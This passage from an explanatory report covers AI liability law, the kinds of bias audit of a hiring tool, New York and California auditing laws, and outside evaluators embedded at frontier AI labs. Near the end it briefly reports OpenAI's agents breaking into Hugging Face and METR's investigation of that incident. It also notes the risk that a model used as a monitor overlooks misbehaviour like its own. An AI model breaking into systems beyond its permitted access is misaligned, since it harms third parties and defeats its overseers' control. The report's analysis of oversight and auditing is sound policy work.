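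| Colorado consumer protection law | Breach of the 2024 AI law | Up to $20,000 per violation | AI law repealed; replacement applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Russian draft of March 2026 | Harm from a defect that reasonable care would have revealed | Compensation | Proposal; left out of the law |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury or damage from a defective product | Compensation, without an upper limit | Adopted; covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

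The EU's ceiling is normally the higher of the two figures. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the 2026 amendments extended the lower ceiling for small companies to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger.

In Colorado, the penalty can depend more on the number of people affected than on the size of the company, because the state's consumer protection law can count each consumer as a separate violation. If the same maximum of $20,000 per violation applies under the replacement law, an employer that failed to inform 100 rejected applicants about its hiring tool could in theory owe $2 million. Such a sum is unlikely for an honest mistake, because the attorney general has promised to concentrate on egregious cases.

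Fines go to the state, so someone harmed by an AI system has to claim compensation separately. The Russian draft's liability rules would have given victims a specific basis for such claims, but Denuo reports that parliament removed them, so victims have to rely on the general rules of the Civil Code.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. Victims do not have to prove negligence, but they must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm. A court will presume that the product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. Suppose the developer of an AI system for lift doors skips a legally required test and a door crushes a passenger's hand. The passenger would not have to explain what was wrong with the model,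 though the developer could still try to prove that the system was not defective.

This directive will rarely help a rejected job applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not a lost salary or discrimination in itself. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims over AI, including some about discrimination, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

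Applicants therefore have to rely mainly on equality law, usually in claims against the employer. The AI Act may help them obtain evidence. Under the amended Article 77, a public body that enforces equality law can ask the market surveillance authority for the firm's documentation, and the authority must get it from the firm if necessary. If the documentation shows that the firm measured an error rate of 11% for one group and sold the tool without a safeguard, the equality body has much of the evidence it needs.

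## How outside auditors check compliance

An authority that inspects 20 of the 1,000 hiring tools on its market each year would need 50 years to inspect them all. Private auditors could check far more, and several American laws now rely on them. But "audit" can mean any of three different checks, and a company that advertises an audit may not say which one it bought.

### Paperwork, process and the system itself

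An **audit of paperwork** compares documents with a list of requirements. For the hiring tool, the auditor would confirm that the risk model, test report and guide exist, cover what the law requires and are consistent with one another. This is quick and cheap, but it doesn't establish that the documents are accurate.

A **process audit** checks whether the firm did what its documents describe. The auditor interviews staff, reviews a random sample of test records and asks who approved the last release. A good result means the firm works carefully, but the tools it sells may still be biased.

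In an **independent test**, the auditor runs the system and records what it does. The result doesn't depend on the firm's paperwork, but it applies only to the version tested and to applications like those in the test. It doesn't show whether the firm would notice a new fault on its own.

Auditors can combine source code inspection with testing. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University inspected the source code of pymetrics, a company whose games screen job applicants, and tested its software, finding that it met the four-fifths rule as the company claimed. Pymetrics funded the work, and the researchers did not examine whether doing well in the games predicts doing well in a job.

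### Following one number to its source

Suppose the hiring firm's guide gives an impact ratio of 0.81 between groups B and A, just above the four-fifths threshold. An auditor can follow that number back in five steps:

1. **From the guide to the test report.** She checks that the report gives the same figure, for the version on sale and for the cutoff that employers use.
2. **From the report to the records.** She counts the rows herself. The tool selected 305 of 1,000 people in group A (30.5%) and 99 of 400 in group B (24.75%), which gives 0.81.
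3. **From the records to the applications.** She picks 50 rows at random, finds the original applications and checks their dates and group labels. She also asks the employer that supplied the data how many applications it sent.
4. **A rerun.** She runs the same version on the same applications. The selections should match, apart from small differences if the tool's output varies.
5. **A fresh sample.** She gets new applications directly from the employer and repeats the test.

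The employer's answer to the question in step 3 can change the result. Suppose the employer says it sent 1,450 applications, not 1,400, and the firm had removed 50 from group B because they were poor scans, which the tool would have rejected. With those people included, group B's selection rate is 22% (99 of 450) and the ratio falls to 0.72.

The rerun would not reveal this, because it uses the same incomplete file and gives 0.81 again. If the true ratio is 0.72, even a fresh sample of 1,400 would show convincingly that it is below 0.80 only about one time in four. Comparing the two counts always reveals the gap, as long as the employer kept its own count.

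A fresh sample can also make a correct claim look false. A tool with a true ratio of 0.81 would score below 0.80 in about 44 of 100 such samples. The auditor should therefore report a range rather than only a pass or fail.

| What is wrong with the claim of 0.81 | Audit of paperwork | Audit of process | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test report gives 0.74 | Surfaces | Surfaces | May stay hidden, because of chance |
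| The firm never ran the test | Stays hidden if the report looks complete | Surfaces unless the firm forged the records | Stays hidden if the true ratio is near 0.81 |
| The firm left out 50 applicants | Stays hidden | Surfaces if the auditor asks the employer for its count | Often stays hidden |
| The firm tested an older version | Surfaces only if the report names the version | Surfaces | Surfaces if the new version selects different people |
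| The employer interviews only the top 200 | Stays hidden | Surfaces only if the auditor visits the employer | Surfaces only in a test at that cutoff |
| The tool picks the wrong people in both groups | Stays hidden | Stays hidden | Surfaces only in a test of accuracy |

The ratio in the last row is correct but falsely reassuring, because a tool that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio near 1.

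### New York City's bias audits

The longest-running evidence on compulsory audits of hiring software comes from New York City, which has enforced its Local Law 144 of 2021 since 5 July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

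The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. She may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. She must not have helped build or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the seller beyond her fee.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under discrimination law. For tools that give scores, the city's rules require auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which can be very different from the share that gets an interview. In the earlier example of 5,000 men and 5,000 women, the ratio was 0.67 among the top 200 applicants. It would be roughly 0.9 for applicants scoring above the median, if scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

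An auditor can do all this with a spreadsheet of past results, without running the tool. In the hiring case, she would complete step 2 but could miss the 50 applicants removed from the file.

Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

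The figures suggest widespread non-compliance but can't prove it, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside other factors can conclude that it is exempt, and need not tell anyone. If an employer's website shows no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, uses one that the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law.

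The possible compliance rates therefore vary widely. With 18 audits, compliance would be 90% if only 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, and 9% if 200 did.

A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, examined enforcement by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years, which is unsurprising because an applicant has little chance of knowing that a missing web page broke the law. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

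Using an unaudited tool for a year could lead to $546,500 in fines, at up to $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each later day, but weak enforcement makes that unlikely.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who had worked with the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data, lobbying had narrowed the definition of which tools the law covered, and people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The cheapest fix would be to require every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims an exemption, why. Failing to declare would then be a violation that inspectors could detect without visiting the employer.

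### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI systems. Neither law requires any company to have an AI system audited.

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether these organizations have enough technical expertise and are free from the assessed company's control. They may charge that company market rates but may not tie the fee to the result. Each year they must report to the state on their methods and any changes in their funding,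 but they don't have to report what they found at any company.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, due by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit". The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. This mostly describes an audit of process, so someone who only reran a hiring tool on new applications might not need to register.

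The most useful rule in AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe any matters within its scope that she did not assess and any material gaps in her evidence. A reader of a report on the hiring tool could learn that nobody had asked the employer for its count. However, the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the company she audited.

The law also forbids auditors to check their own work. They may not assign staff who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job at the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version only bars them from discussing a job with the company during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of several of these rules.

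The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If the final version cost the same and 100 auditors registered, their fees would have to average $50,000 to $100,000 a year to cover the cost, which a two-person auditing business could hardly afford.

The software industry opposed SB 813. In a letter to its author, BSA (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, made four main objections:

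- The law is premature, because California has not decided which uses of AI need an outside audit or what an audit should examine.
- It sets few minimum qualifications, such as experience or accreditation, so a state designation could lend credibility to weak auditors.
- California's criteria could diverge from international standards.
- In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that a company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so companies may feel forced to buy audits that are voluntary on paper.

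The second objection is the strongest, because the law leaves the agency to set the standard. The first is hard to reconcile with the rest of the letter, in which BSA welcomed the removal of a state commission that would have written safety standards for auditors to apply. Pressure from lawsuits is not obviously bad, because it gives a voluntary scheme some force. BSA would rather have companies run risk programmes and write impact assessments, but there is little evidence that such assessments change decisions.

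The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists four California bills, including the frontier-model law SB 53, whose earlier versions required outside audits. None of those requirements became law. In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that mandates annual audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). According to the committee, the Illinois bill gives auditors all the material they reasonably need and requires developers to publish summaries of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

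### Outsiders inside the laboratories

The frontier laboratories Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start before the standards are ready.

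Two of the six have already given outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look slightly stronger than it is, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can ask its examiners to leave.

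A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. The table compares these agreements with METR's work at Anthropic and METR's August 2026 inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

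| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people with company laptops, offices and internal tools | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data; METR may criticise each redaction |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with limits on what they may see | Apollo publishes reports and may explain the limits on its work | OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for a delay |
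| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Transluce publishes its findings | Same as for Apollo |
| METR's inquiry at OpenAI | Three people on site for six days, on dates and questions that OpenAI set | METR published a report | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run it.

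Access matters because much can go wrong before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about whether the company's monitoring works.

Redaction can keep much of what auditors learn through access out of their published reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, a broader right than the one in the table. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of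 evidence are missing but have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

METR used its right to disagree with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A company reviewing itself would have had a strong incentive to conclude that they had not.

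### An inquiry with $400,000 of free credits

An auditor can depend on a company that does not pay it, as METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators had to analyse more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The work used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, notes that the investigation relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

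Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers themselves warned this could weaken the investigation. A model might overlook misbehaviour that resembles its own. Having a competitor's model read some of the transcripts would be a useful check, provided OpenAI let them leave its systems.

METR's dependence on companies for access is probably a bigger problem than the money. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and $400,000 is less than 1% of that. But METR could not have bought the transcripts anywhere else. It admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

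OpenAI also decided what METR would examine, and excluded earlier incidents during training, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A law would have to guarantee such access, because a company that grants it voluntarily can always withdraw it. Any company taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could have left partway through for any reason.

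### Payment, standards and people

A long-standing objection to private audits is that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports an unfavourable result may lose the client to one who reports a better result. Evidence of this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

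For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and remeasured some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors under the usual rules to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories reduced their pollution. Auditors of AI systems face much the same incentives, although an AI system is harder to measure than a chimney.

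California's ban on auditor fees tied to results still lets a company choose a lenient auditor and drop a strict one. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, according to the Assembly committee. For hiring tools, a regulator could collect a flat fee from each developer and assign auditors at random. Developers could then no longer pick an auditor who understands their product, so the regulator should draw only from auditors qualified for that kind of system.

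A shortage of standards is harder to fix quickly. Two auditors can examine the same tool and disagree because one compared how often each group scored above the median, while the other compared how often each group scored high enough for an interview. New York avoided this by prescribing the calculation, which makes results easier to compare but hides the gap between groups among the highest-scoring candidates. A reasonable compromise would be to require a few fixed calculations and let auditors add others if they explain why.

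Few people are qualified to audit AI systems. Business groups opposing AB 1405 called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly committee quotes. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the assessment of both companies. An earlier note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explained that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would license auditors and require large frontier developers to use one twice a year. Licensing would keep out the worst auditors but worsen the shortage at first.

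Graded levels of assurance would make the most of a small supply of auditors. Financial auditors already distinguish limited assurance, in which they report that they noticed nothing wrong, from reasonable assurance, in which they test enough evidence to give a positive opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels for AI companies, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

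For the hiring tool, the lowest grade could mean that an auditor had read the file, the middle grade that she had traced its main claims back to the applications, and the highest that she had also tested the tool on fresh data from several employers. A small firm could start with the lowest grade, and a city council with thousands of applicants could insist on a higher one. Sales staff may say "independently audited" and leave out the grade, so the guide should show the grade beside every figure it covers.
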